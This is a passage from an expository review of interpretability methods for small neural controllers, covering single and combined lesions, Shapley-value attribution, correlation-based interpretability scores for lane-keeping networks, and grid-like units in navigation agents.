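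These objections concern what to call the agent's internal states and how far the method extends, so they do not undermine the neuron-level account. Beer used the connection weights, the response fields of single neurons and the order in which those neurons became active to derive the prediction about the connection from neuron 12 to neuron 9. The response fields alone could not have shown when to cut the connection. Zednik (2011) argues that some dynamical explanations are also mechanistic, and that they are well suited to mechanisms whose parts are spread over brain, body and environment. Beer's account fits this description because it assigns some parts of the mechanism to particular neurons and connections, and others to the agent's movement and the falling object.

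It is less certain how widely the account applies. Seven of fourteen evolutionary runs produced agents that scored above 90%, but Beer analysed only the best agent and did not establish whether the others work in the same way. Fitzpatrick's agent also relied on width and used a broadly similar strategy, but a change of shape affected it only during one early period, without the repeated flips that Beer observed.

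## A Space Invaders network damaged one unit at a time and in combinations

Lesions identified the forager's command neuron, but nobody knew beforehand which neuron they should identify. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions and other standard methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The chip ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical one ran the Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and interfere with any of its 3,510 transistors. The chip is not a learned controller, and it controlled nothing in this experiment, because the simulation only started up games with no player input.

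### Transistors that seem to belong to one game

Jonas and Kording forced each transistor on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. Each of those 186 is necessary for only one of the games, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might mistakenly conclude that some of them are dedicated to Donkey Kong.

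Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to any game. A game fails without a given transistor if the game happens to need that transistor's function to start up, and the pattern is unlikely to carry over to a fourth game.

Recording the activity of individual transistors was no more informative. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, which would count as a tuning curve in a brain. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they plotted was directly related to pixel brightness. The apparent tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

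The results are hard to interpret partly because starting a game involves many different operations, and the only measure was whether the first frame appeared. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter controlled which code the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. The lesions also held transistors "on", which can send a false signal into the rest of the circuit, so holding them "off" might have produced a different list.

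### A small network that plays the game

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied the problem in a network that plays Space Invaders, where damage can lower the score by varying amounts. A separate network, which they left undamaged, compresses each game frame to six numbers. The controller takes the numbers from two frames as its 12 inputs, because one frame does not show which way a laser beam is travelling. It chooses among six actions.

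The researchers evolved the controller with NEAT, an algorithm that alters a network's wiring as well as its weights. The network they selected has 19 neurons and 51 working connections, some of which feed activity back. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for choosing actions at random. It scored 175 when they fed it noise instead of the game, and 129 when they shuffled its weights.

Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned a connection by stopping it from passing on any signal, and lesioned a neuron by doing this to all its connections. Each damaged network then played 512 trials of 16 games. Removing input neuron −1 or −9 (negative labels mark the inputs) lowered the score considerably. Most other single-neuron lesions had a negligible effect, but removing neuron 4 or neuron −5 improved the score.

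The most damaging connection to cut was the one from neuron 0 to itself, even though removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including this one, had almost no effect.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 excites it strongly, but its inhibitory connection to itself limits its activity, so the agent can choose other actions. Without this self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the agent sits still. Removing the whole neuron also removes the excitation from −4, so the inhibition is no longer needed.

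In an example with invented numbers, input −4 raises neuron 0 by 0.8, the loop lowers it by 0.5, and neuron 4, which represents one of the actions the intact network chooses most often, has a value of 0.6. The agent performs whichever action has the higher value.

| Connections cut | Neuron 0 ("no action") | Neuron 4 | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.6 | plays |
| Loop | 0.8 | 0.6 | freezes |
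| Input from −4 | 0 | 0.6 | plays |
| Both | 0 | 0.6 | plays |

Fakhar and Hilgetag confirmed the important rows in the real network. Cutting only the input from −4 did no harm, and cutting both that input and the loop restored the performance lost when only the loop was cut. In a game they recorded with the loop cut, inputs −1 and −4 tended to move in opposite directions. Input −1 is one of the main inputs to neuron 4, and when activity in −1 faded, neuron 4 faded too and neuron 0 took over. Evolution could have deleted the connection from −4 but instead added a second connection to cancel it, which is wasteful.

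Neuroscientists call this pattern the Sprague effect, after a 1966 study of vision in cats. A first lesion causes a deficit, and a second lesion elsewhere reverses it. Researchers still partly dispute how the effect arises in brains, where plasticity may play a role. The Space Invaders network could not adapt after the damage, so one inhibitory loop and competition between two outputs are enough to produce the effect.

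### Averaging over every combination of lesions

Cutting connections in pairs would have exposed this interaction, but a researcher cannot know in advance whether two, three or ten elements are involved. The Shapley value takes all combinations into account. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, and Fakhar and Hilgetag compare it to splitting an office's energy bill according to what each tenant uses. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, including Eytan Ruppin, who had worked on the foragers, had already adapted the idea to lesions in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) applies the method to evolved foraging controllers of up to 100 elements.

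Let v(S) be the score of a network in which only the elements in the set S are intact. The contribution of element i to that set is the change in score when the researcher restores i:

Δᵢ(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The Shapley value γᵢ is the average of this change over all n! orderings R of the n elements, where Sᵢ(R) is the set of elements that come before i in the ordering:

γᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_R Δᵢ(Sᵢ(R))

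In the ordering B, C, A, D, for example, A's contribution is the score with B, C and A intact minus the score with only B and C intact. Interchangeable elements receive the same value, and an element that never changes the score receives 0. A negative value means the network does better, on average, without the element. The values add up to the intact network's score minus its score with all elements removed.

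The formula gives a sensible answer for the two redundant units from the first section, either of which can supply the output of 0.4 alone. Lesioning either unit alone has no effect. In the ordering A, B, unit A adds 0.4 and B adds nothing, and in the ordering B, A the roles reverse. Each unit therefore has a Shapley value of 0.2, and the two values add up to the full output of 0.4.

Very different circuits also produce the same values. In the table, "half each" means each unit supplies 0.2, and "both needed" means the output is 0 unless both units are intact.

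| Circuit | Output without A | Output without B | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Half each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.4 |

Single lesions can distinguish the three circuits, but Shapley values cannot. The last column also distinguishes them. It shows another measure that Fakhar and Hilgetag used, the joint contribution of two elements minus what each contributes when the other is missing. The result is negative when the elements overlap and positive when they contribute more together than separately.

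There are 524,288 combinations of intact and missing elements for 19 neurons, and more than two quadrillion for 51 connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore drew 1,000 random orderings of the neurons and another 1,000 of the connections. They worked through each ordering, testing the network with and without each element in turn, and scored each combination by its average over 16 games. The analysis covered about 70,000 combinations, or more than a million games. They found that 1,000 orderings gave values consistent with those from larger samples, but warned that other networks may need more.

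### The new ranking

Neuron 0 now ranked first, although it had seemed unimportant in the single lesions. Input −4 had a negative value, whereas in the single lesions neurons 4 and −5 had seemed to hinder the network. Among the connections, the loop from neuron 0 to itself had the highest value, followed by the connection from −1 to 4. That second place fits the mechanism, because neuron 4 needs the input from −1 to stay above "no action". The connection from −4 to 0 had a large negative value.

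The invented numbers reproduce the main contrast among the connections. Playing scores 1 and freezing scores 0. Restoring the loop changes nothing if the input from −4 is missing and adds 1 if it is present, so the loop's value, the average of the two changes, is 0.5. Restoring the input subtracts 1 if the loop is missing and changes nothing if it is present, so the input's value is −0.5. A researcher who cut only the input would have seen no effect and dismissed it as unimportant.

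Fakhar and Hilgetag then calculated the interaction for every pair of connections, using 100 orderings instead of 1,000 to save computation. They kept only the pairs more than two standard deviations from the average, and in several of these a second lesion restored performance. The most prominent pair was the loop and the connection from −4, with a strongly positive interaction that they call "net-synergy". In the invented example this interaction is +1 only because the loop cancels the harm that the other connection does. The two connections produce nothing useful together, and the agent plays equally well with both or with neither. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that the number of such pairs depends on their arbitrary cut-off.

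They also measured how much each lesion altered the correlations between the activities of all the neurons. The lesions that altered these correlations most also tended to lower the score most. This agreement between two apparently different kinds of evidence might have reassured someone using single lesions that their ranking was right. However, the changes in correlations showed no such relation to the Shapley values. As in the pendulum networks, some of these changes may also come from the different situations that a failing controller faces.

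### What a unit contributes from moment to moment

A Shapley value for the whole game doesn't show when an element mattered. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) extended the method to outputs that vary over time. They used the output signal as v(S) instead of a score, which gives each unit a contribution at every time step. They could then plot this contribution next to the unit's activity trace to see whether the two agreed.

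They began by feeding 30 sine waves of different amplitudes and frequencies into one imaginary neuron. When the neuron added the waves together, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave itself. When the neuron doubled the sum, each contribution was twice as large but kept its shape. Finally, the neuron passed the sum through the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, a function common in neural networks that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. This distorted the contributions, but not in the way that passing each wave through the function separately would have.

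Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so what one input adds depends on the others. If one input is 1 and the only other input is 0, the first contributes tanh(1), or 0.76. If the other input is 3 instead, the first adds 0.76 when it comes first in the ordering, but only 0.004 when it comes second, because tanh(3) is already 0.995. Its contribution is the average of the two, 0.38. The first input's trace would be flat at 1 in both cases, even though its contribution is half as large in the second.

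Fakhar and colleagues next studied an echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal connections keep their random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. The network had 36 internal units and learned to continue a chaotic signal, the Mackey–Glass series, by feeding its own output back to itself. It is a predictor rather than a controller, with no environment to sense or act on. This removes one complication of the closed loop, although a lesion can still alter later activity through the feedback.

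In this network, a node's activity trace was a poor guide to its contribution to the output. The activity of node 32 stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, so the node looks inactive on an ordinary plot, but its contribution was large. Three other nodes had very similar traces, yet the correlation between activity and contribution was strongly positive for one, strongly negative for another and absent for the third. These results contradicted the researchers' expectation that activity would differ from contribution but still be a good indicator of it.

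Output weights partly explain why a node's activity differs from its contribution. Node 22, which had the largest weight, had a small range of activity and a widely varying contribution, while node 12, which had the smallest weight, showed the opposite. This pattern held over 50 repetitions with different random seeds. A second echo state network, which had to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by its input, also showed a mismatch between activity and contribution.

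A researcher who knows the output weights can find the scaling without lesions. Multiplying each node's activity by its output weight gives another set of contributions, and apart from a constant these also add up exactly to the output. The two sets differ because removing a node changes the activity of the nodes it feeds. Shapley contributions include these indirect effects, while weighted activity captures only the node's direct effect on the output. Since both sets add up correctly, adding up correctly is not enough to establish either as the only valid measure of contribution. Researchers who have only recorded traces, as is usual in neuroscience, can't compute either set, so the warning about quiet units still applies to them.

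### How much the method can establish

The most obvious limit is the amount of computation required. With 1,000 orderings and 16 episodes per combination, a single layer of 400 units, like the one in the pendulum networks, would need 6.4 million episodes. Measuring interactions takes even more computation, because 51 connections form 1,275 pairs and each pair requires several Shapley estimates. Fakhar and Hilgetag regard computation as the method's main limitation and use sampling to reduce it. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* offers variants that require less computation. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to a model with 56 billion parameters. The computation required depends mainly on how many units the researcher chooses to lesion and how long each test takes, so a large model is manageable if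 the lesioned units are large too.

Computing the Shapley value more precisely would not settle what it means, because it mostly averages over networks that are already damaged. In a random ordering of 19 neurons, a given neuron is equally likely to come in any position, so the case in which all the others are intact gets only 1/19 of the weight, about 5%. For a connection, that case gets about 2%. In nearly half of the orderings, fewer than half of the other neurons are working. The network is never in that state during normal play, and evolution never selected it for how it behaves there.

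Removing neuron 0 from the intact network had almost no effect, so its first-place rank comes from combinations in which other neurons were also missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this rank to the loop, but lesioning the neuron removes both the loop and the excitation from −4, so no combination of neuron lesions removes the loop but leaves the excitation. The mechanism they found explains the values of the two connections well but not the value of the neuron, and the combinations that put it first remain unexplained.

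Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. That is fair if the goal is to measure how much each element contributes across all possible coalitions, which is how they define causation in this study. But a single lesion does show what the intact network loses when one neuron is removed. For neuron 0 that is almost nothing, though it would be a mistake to infer that nothing inside the neuron matters. They do not directly address the objection about unrealistic networks. The echo state study comes closer to addressing it, because Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output weights after each lesion to keep the damaged network as stable and functional as possible. They report that retraining did not change the overall pattern. It does change what is measured, however, because a node's contribution is then what it adds to a network that has already adjusted to the damage.

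The Space Invaders network was also a weak player. It scored 337, while a human averages 1,652 and a well-known deep network scores 1,976, and it could earn about half of its score with only noise as input. It had reached 1,300 points during evolution, so Fakhar and Hilgetag may have selected it partly for a lucky run. They say they wanted a compact network that had learned the task to some degree, and did not tune it for performance. This is a reasonable defence of the central result, because one clear case is enough to show that single lesions can miss an important connection. But one case cannot show how common such misses are in skilled controllers, and Fakhar and Hilgetag say larger networks need further study before anyone can estimate this.

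Even a perfect ranking would not reveal the algorithm. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that a Shapley value does not show what an element computes, and they present the ranking as a way to decide where to look. In the Space Invaders network, the ranking narrowed 51 connections to the two worth examining, but the explanation came from the wiring diagram, the recorded activity and the double cut.

Better measures could close some of the remaining gap. A single score combines dodging, aiming and firing, much as the chip's ability to start a game depended on many operations. Fakhar and Hilgetag propose calculating each neuron's contribution to each part of the behaviour separately, and also neurons' contributions to one another, which the game score doesn't measure. They recommend using single lesions to test a stated hypothesis rather than to map functions onto parts. Beer ran such a test when he briefly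 cut the connection between two of the catcher's interneurons.

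## Lane-keeping controllers with nineteen neurons

In 2020, researchers in Austria and the United States presented a controller that steers a real car with 19 neurons, the same number as the Space Invaders network. One of them said that the role of every neuron can be identified. This is one of the strongest claims for reading single neurons in a controller.

### Thirty-two features and 253 synapses

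Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, call their design a neural circuit policy. A convolutional front end reduces each camera image to 32 features, and 19 neurons turn these features into a steering command through 253 synapses. According to *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from IST Austria, one of the institutes involved, the researchers trained both parts together on many hours of video of human driving in the Boston area, paired with the right steering for each situation.

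*Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) describes the layout of a 19-neuron policy. Twelve interneurons receive the features and pass signals to six command neurons, which drive a single motor neuron that outputs the steering. Connections among the command neurons give the network a memory of earlier images. Most possible connections are missing. "Command" describes only a neuron's position in the wiring here, whereas researchers named the foragers' command neuron for what happened when they clamped it.

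The neurons are of a type called liquid time-constant, or LTC. Each one obeys the equation

dxᵢ/dt = gᵢ(eᵢ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ gⱼᵢ · σ(aⱼᵢyⱼ + bⱼᵢ) · (eⱼᵢ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the neuron's potential, and yⱼ is either another neuron's potential or an input feature. The first term is a leak that pulls the potential back to its resting value eᵢ with strength gᵢ. Each synapse pulls the potential towards its own value, eⱼᵢ, with a strength of at most gⱼᵢ. The function σ, also used in the equation for Beer's circle-catching agent, gives the fraction of that maximum strength that applies at a given moment.

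The neurons in Beer's agent had fixed time constants. The time constant of an LTC neuron is 1/(gᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼᵢ · σ(aⱼᵢyⱼ + bⱼᵢ)), so it changes with the input. Suppose a neuron has a leak of strength 1, a resting value of 0 and one synapse, which pulls it towards 1 with a maximum strength of 3. While the synapse is closed, the neuron settles at 0 with a time constant of 1. Fully opening the synapse raises the value at which the neuron settles to 3/4 and shortens the time constant to 1/4.

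Each synapse has four adjustable numbers in this equation, so the 253 synapses account for only about a thousand of the system's 75,000 parameters. Nearly all the others belong to the front end. Even a perfect account of the 19 neurons would explain how the 32 features become a steering command, but not how the image becomes the features. Researchers usually study the front end with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence it most. In simulated drives, Farsang and colleagues found that these pixels lay mainly on the road in summer and along its edges in winter.

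### The claim and the plots behind it

Ramin Hasani, one of the designers, says in the press release that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and that this degree of interpretability is impossible in larger deep learning models.

Lechner and colleagues support the claim with three sets of plots. The first uses colour to show each neuron's output during a drive, and the second does the same for each neuron's time constant, which they call its coupling sensitivity. The third plots the activity of individual cells against the network's output, with colour showing the steering angle. It compares 13 cells of the neural circuit policy with 64 cells of an LSTM, a standard recurrent network.

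Whether these plots are enough depends on what "role" means. An engineer investigating a bad turn could look up what each neuron was doing at that moment and which neurons it connects to. This is practical with 19 neurons, and if Hasani meant only that, the claim is fair. But "role" usually means what a neuron contributes to the decision, and the plots show only that its activity varies with the steering. The paper's robustness tests did involve an intervention, but it was noise added to the camera image, which affects all the neurons together.

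The approach grew out of smaller controllers with wiring borrowed from the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), describes controllers based on the worm's tap-withdrawal circuit, which makes it back away from a tap. The researchers tuned such circuits with a search algorithm and transferred them to real robots, and one controller parked a small rover. To interpret the controllers, they compared changes in each neuron's activity with changes in a motor neuron's activity, and used the comparison to calculate how much the neuron contributed. The echo state networks in the previous section showed that a neuron's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution, so the calculated contributions need to be tested separately.

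### Correlation as an interpretability score

Later studies supplemented visual inspection with a numerical measure. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues had several kinds of network drive in a simulator built from real recordings. They calculated the absolute correlation between each neuron's activity and the course of the road, then averaged it over all the neurons. They treat a higher average as better interpretability.

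By this measure, the type of neuron mattered more than the wiring. LTC networks with 19 neurons scored 0.66 in summer and 0.64 in winter with sparse wiring, and 0.66 and 0.70 when every neuron was connected to every other. The wiring mattered more for CT-RNNs, older continuous-time networks whose neurons have fixed time constants. With 64 neurons, they scored 0.57 in summer with sparse wiring and 0.40 with dense wiring.

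In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) applied a similar score to nine kinds of network, each with 19 densely connected neurons. Each network drove 1 km in summer and 1 km in winter. This time they correlated the neurons' activity with the network's own steering output, reasoning that the steering follows the road.

Some of the nine contain a newer type of neuron, the LRC, described in *Liquid Resistance Liquid Capacitance Networks* (Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu, 2024). It resembles an LTC neuron, but its rate of change is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the neuron's inputs and state. When the factor is close to 0, the neuron hardly changes, so its activity is smoother. LC networks apply the same factor to the simpler neurons of a CT-RNN. The gated networks in the table, the LSTM and its relatives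 the GRU and the MGU, use learned gates to control what they retain from earlier steps.

| Network | Correlation, summer | Correlation, winter | Steering error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated (LSTM, GRU, MGU) | 0.38–0.45 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.145–0.146 |
| CT-RNN | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.218 |
| LC (two versions) | 0.46–0.48 | 0.43–0.53 | 0.163–0.173 |
| LTC | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.181 |
| LRC, same activation function for all of a neuron's outgoing synapses | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.139 |
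| LRC, separate activation function for each synapse | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.142 |

Farsang and Grosu conclude that the LRC networks are the most interpretable. The winter results support this more clearly than the summer results, in which LTC networks did at least as well as LRC networks. LTC networks had much higher correlations than the gated networks but steered less accurately, so high correlations are not a by-product of good steering.

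The values also vary widely around the averages. For the LTC and LRC networks, the standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some neurons must follow the steering much less closely than the average suggests. This makes the average weak evidence for a claim about every neuron.

### High scores for idle neurons

Training has shaped the front end to extract road curvature, and the neurons receive signals that depend on it, directly or through other neurons. So a neuron's activity can track every bend even if it has no working connection to the motor neuron, as unit B's did in the first section's sum circuit. If one neuron in a lane-keeping network did all the steering and the other 18 copied its activity without affecting the steering, the network would still get a perfect score of 1.

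A neuron can also be essential despite a low score. Suppose the steering command is the curvature of the road plus a correction for the car's distance from the lane centre, and one neuron carries the correction. If the correction varies a tenth as much as the curvature and is independent of it, that neuron's correlation with the steering command is about 0.1. Without the neuron, the car would not steer back to the lane centre, and small errors would add up until it left the road.

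When Farsang and colleagues enlarged a sparse CT-RNN from 19 to 64 neurons, the correlation between its neurons' activity and the steering fell from 0.65 to 0.57 in summer. With strong noise in the images, however, the larger network left the road in 5% of its summer runs, compared with 20% for the smaller one. Farsang and Grosu also found that extra neurons made networks less interpretable, and suggest that a small network has to learn more meaningful features per neuron. But the extra neurons may also be useful in ways that don't make their activity proportional to the steering. Such neurons would be counted as uninterpretable under the correlation measure, even if a person could easily describe what they do.

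Smooth activity can raise the score too. Two unrelated signals that change slowly will often drift in the same direction, or in opposite directions, for much of a short drive. Both cases raise the score because it is based on the absolute value of the correlation. For unrelated, normally distributed signals, the average absolute correlation is 0.08 over 100 independent moments but 0.27 over ten. A 1 km drive contains many camera images, but it may contain few independent moments if the road and the neurons change slowly. This effect may account for part of the LRC networks' advantage over the gated networks.

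### Controls for the correlation

Testing the 19 neurons untrained would show how much of the score comes from the architecture. Researchers could keep a trained front end, give the neurons random weights and record their activity on images from a drive. If random LRC neurons scored 0.6, a score of 0.65 after training would be weak evidence that the neurons had learned anything easy to interpret. The front end should stay the same because features that already track the road could give even random neurons a high correlation.

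Matching the trajectories would also help. Because the simulator is a closed loop, a network that weaves across its lane receives different images from one that holds a steady line. Its steering, which Farsang and Grosu use as the reference signal, also differs. Playing the same recorded drive to every network and using the road's curvature as the reference would remove both differences. Researchers could then correlate the same neural activity with the curvature of an unrelated stretch of road to estimate how much correlation to expect by chance.

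Even with these controls, the score would show only covariation. Researchers would still need lesions to test whether the steering depends on a neuron, and the equation for LTC neurons makes lesions less straightforward than in ordinary networks. A neuron whose potential is set to 0 still affects the neurons it feeds, because each of its outgoing synapses stays open by the fraction σ(bⱼᵢ), which is one half when b is 0. Closing the synapses removes this influence but also changes the time constants of the receiving neurons. In the earlier numerical example, closing the open synapse lengthens the receiving neuron's time constant from 1/4 to 1. A lesion could therefore make the car turn late as well as too little, and measuring only the size of the steering error might miss the delay. Holding the neuron at its average potential keeps the receiving neurons closer to their usual speed.

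### A decision tree for every neuron

Judging neurons by their correlation with the steering assumes that an interpretable neuron is one that follows the output. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues instead start from the idea that each neuron should represent one strategy within the task. In a walking robot, for example, one neuron might follow the phases of the gait and another might handle recovery from a slip.

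To find out what a neuron stands for, researchers run the controller and record the neuron's activity and the state of the world, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. They then train a decision tree to predict the activity from the state. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which compares part of the state with a threshold. The answers along a decision path, which runs from the first question to a prediction, combine into a logical statement such as "the angle is above 0.5 and the speed is below 2". This statement labels the neuron when its activity is in the corresponding range.

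A deployed robot may not have access to the true state of the world, so Wang and colleagues also train a classifier that predicts the decision path from the neuron's activity. An engineer could then read a description of the current strategy from the neuron alone.

They use these paths to measure disentanglement, the degree to which different neurons stand for different things. One measure, the mutual information gap, is based on how much a neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about whether the controller is on a given path. For each path, they subtract the second-largest reduction from any neuron from the largest, then divide the difference by the initial uncertainty about the path. They average the results over all paths. They also correct for overlap between paths, such as "moving forward fast" and "moving forward slowly".

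For example, a path that applies half of the time has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Suppose the best neuron provides 0.8 bits about it and the runner-up provides 0.5, of which 0.2 come only from an overlap with another path. The runner-up then counts for 0.3 bits, and the gap is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

On a set of classical control problems, including the pendulum, LSTMs had an average gap of 0.23. ODE-RNNs, whose state follows a differential equation between inputs, had a gap of 0.31. Wang and colleagues also checked whether their measures of disentanglement agreed with the quality of the explanations, which they judged by compactness. The gap had rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.51 with three measures of compactness. Two other measures of disentanglement had rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.16, so the gap seems to be the most useful disentanglement measure of the three for finding networks with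 short explanations.

A network can have a high correlation score and a low gap. If all 19 neurons carried the same steering signal, the average correlation would be 1. Without the correction for overlap, the gap would be 0, because the second-best neuron would always be as informative as the best. Researchers who call a network interpretable therefore need to say whether they mean that its neurons follow the output or that different neurons carry different information.

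Like the correlation, the gap depends only on recorded activity, so it can't show whether the controller uses a neuron. A decision tree can also pick up coincidences from the closed loop, because a trained controller steers away from some combinations of angle and speed. If the pendulum is always moving fast when its angle is small, a tree may predict the activity equally well from either variable, and the neuron's label will depend on which one the tree happened to use. To separate the two variables, researchers would have to present combinations that the controller normally avoids.

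A method from 2025 partly does this. It labels a policy's neurons with logical combinations of concepts and tests the labels by perturbing the inputs. In a lane-keeping network, a label might be "the car is left of the centre and the road bends right". If the label is correct, moving the car to the right of the centre in the image should change the neuron's activity, while changing the colour of the sky should not. The test gives better evidence than a fitted tree because the experimenter changes one thing at a time. It shows what the neuron responds to, but not whether the controller uses the response.

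Wang and colleagues come closer to that question in an appendix, where they remove single neurons. Removal tests whether the controller depends on a neuron, but not whether the neuron's label is correct. A neuron labelled "recovering from a slip" could be essential only because it supplies a constant signal that keeps other neurons in their working range. A more direct test would be to set the neuron to its normal value during a slip while the robot is walking on firm ground. If the label describes what the neuron does, the robot should start making recovery movements.

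### How much a full check would require

Defenders of small, biologically inspired controllers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that these networks are easy to test. Removing the motor neuron stops the steering, which leaves 18 neurons to lesion. For each network, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues ran 125 episodes per season at each noise level. At that rate, lesioning each neuron alone in both seasons without added noise would take 4,500 episodes, and lesioning all 153 pairs would take another 38,250. This is a lot of simulation, but much less than the million games behind the Space Invaders ranking.

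Replaying recorded images takes even less computation. Lesions among the 18 neurons do not affect the front end in a replay, so researchers need to calculate the 32 features only once per image. Each step of the network then involves only its 253 synapses. Running all 262,144 combinations of intact and missing neurons over a recorded drive of 2,000 images would take about 130 billion synapse calculations, or several times that for a more precise solution of the equation. An ordinary computer could finish in less than a day.

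Sparse wiring makes the results of such lesions easier to explain. If removing an interneuron makes the car cut corners, researchers can list the few command neurons it feeds and clamp them one at a time to find how the damage spreads. They can also use the synapse's term in the equation to calculate each command neuron's direct effect on the motor neuron at any moment. The dense networks that Farsang and Grosu compared lack much of this advantage. In the earlier comparison, a densely wired LTC network had 1,577 synapses, while a sparse one with the same number of neurons had 444.

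Smooth dynamics might reduce the work further. If a neuron's influence changes slowly along the road, testing it at the start, middle and end of a bend may be enough. Beer's agent was harder to study because cutting a connection had the predicted effect only at the right moment. However, a neuron's activity can be smooth even when its influence isn't, so researchers would also need to test some of the moments in between.

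This is a good argument for studying small controllers, but it concerns what researchers could do. The plots and robustness tests in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* don't involve lesioning single neurons, and neither do the comparisons that use correlation as a score. The researchers knew the method, since Hasani used ablation in the thesis to relate the dynamics of recurrent networks to their accuracy on standard sequence data. Wang and colleagues come closest to a causal check in their appendix, but they remove only one neuron at a time. This is a serious limit in a lane-keeping network, where many neurons follow the same curvature and some may be able to compensate for the loss of others. None of these studies combines lesions of several neurons with closed-loop driving and a comparison with untrained networks.

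## Units that look like place cells and grid cells

Researchers studying navigating networks have compared them with untrained networks and removed chosen groups of units, two checks that the lane-keeping studies lacked. In rats and mice, place cells in the hippocampus and grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire according to where the animal is, and head-direction cells fire according to which way it faces. Researchers often give similar units in artificial networks the same names, which suggest a function as well as a pattern of activity.

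A place cell fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, a border cell when it is near a wall, and a head-direction cell when it faces a certain way. A grid cell fires at many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells support path integration, tracking position by adding up one's own movements, and that they help an animal find a direct route to a remembered goal.

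### How a unit earns its name

To label a unit, researchers divide the arena into small squares, average the unit's activity in each, and calculate scores from the resulting map. A common border score compares the average activity near one wall, b, with the average activity away from all the walls, c:

border score = (b − c) / (b + c)

The unit receives the highest of its scores for the four walls. A unit that is three times as active along one wall as in the middle scores 0.5, the usual threshold. For head direction, researchers draw an arrow in each direction, with a length equal to the unit's average activity when the agent faces that way. They add the arrows as vectors and divide the length of the result by the sum of the arrows' lengths. The score ranges from 0 for equal activity in all directions to 1 for activity in only one direction.

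The grid score depends on symmetry. Researchers first correlate the map with shifted copies of itself, which turns a regular pattern into a ring of peaks around a central one. They then rotate the ring and correlate it with the original. A triangular grid matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150, so with r for the correlation at each angle:

grid score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

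A unit with correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 at the matching angles and at most 0.1 at the others gets a score of 0.5. All of these scores measure only how a unit's activity varies with position or direction.

### DeepMind's navigation agent

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, first trained a recurrent network only to path integrate. The network received its speed and rate of turning in a simulated square arena and had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. It had a layer of 512 units just before its output. During training, dropout silenced a random half of these units at each step.

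After training, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) had grid scores above the threshold of 0.37. Another 10.2% resembled head-direction cells and 8.7% resembled border cells. The training targets did not include grid cells. Across 100 retrained networks, 23% of units were grid-like on average. The grids did not appear without dropout or a similar constraint.

The researchers then built a version with 256 such units into an agent that sees its surroundings and learns from rewards to find a hidden goal. The agent earns 10 points each time it reaches the goal, then restarts from a random place. A second recurrent network chooses the agent's actions. It receives the units' current activity and a stored copy of their activity from the last visit to the goal, called the goal code. Banino and colleagues proposed that this network compares the two to work out the distance and direction to the goal.

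One test replaced the goal code with activity recorded at another location. The agent went straight to that location and circled it, searching for a goal that was not there. This is good evidence that the agent uses the code as a memory of a place. But the swap changed all 256 units, so it cannot show that the grid-like units in particular caused this behavior.

A lesion experiment addressed this question by silencing a quarter of the goal code, or 64 units, in different ways. Banino and colleagues report these average scores over 100 episodes:

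| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score |
|---|---|
| The most grid-like | 126.1 |
| Random, but sparing head-direction units | 152.5 |
| Random units with several patches of activity but no grid pattern | 151.7 |

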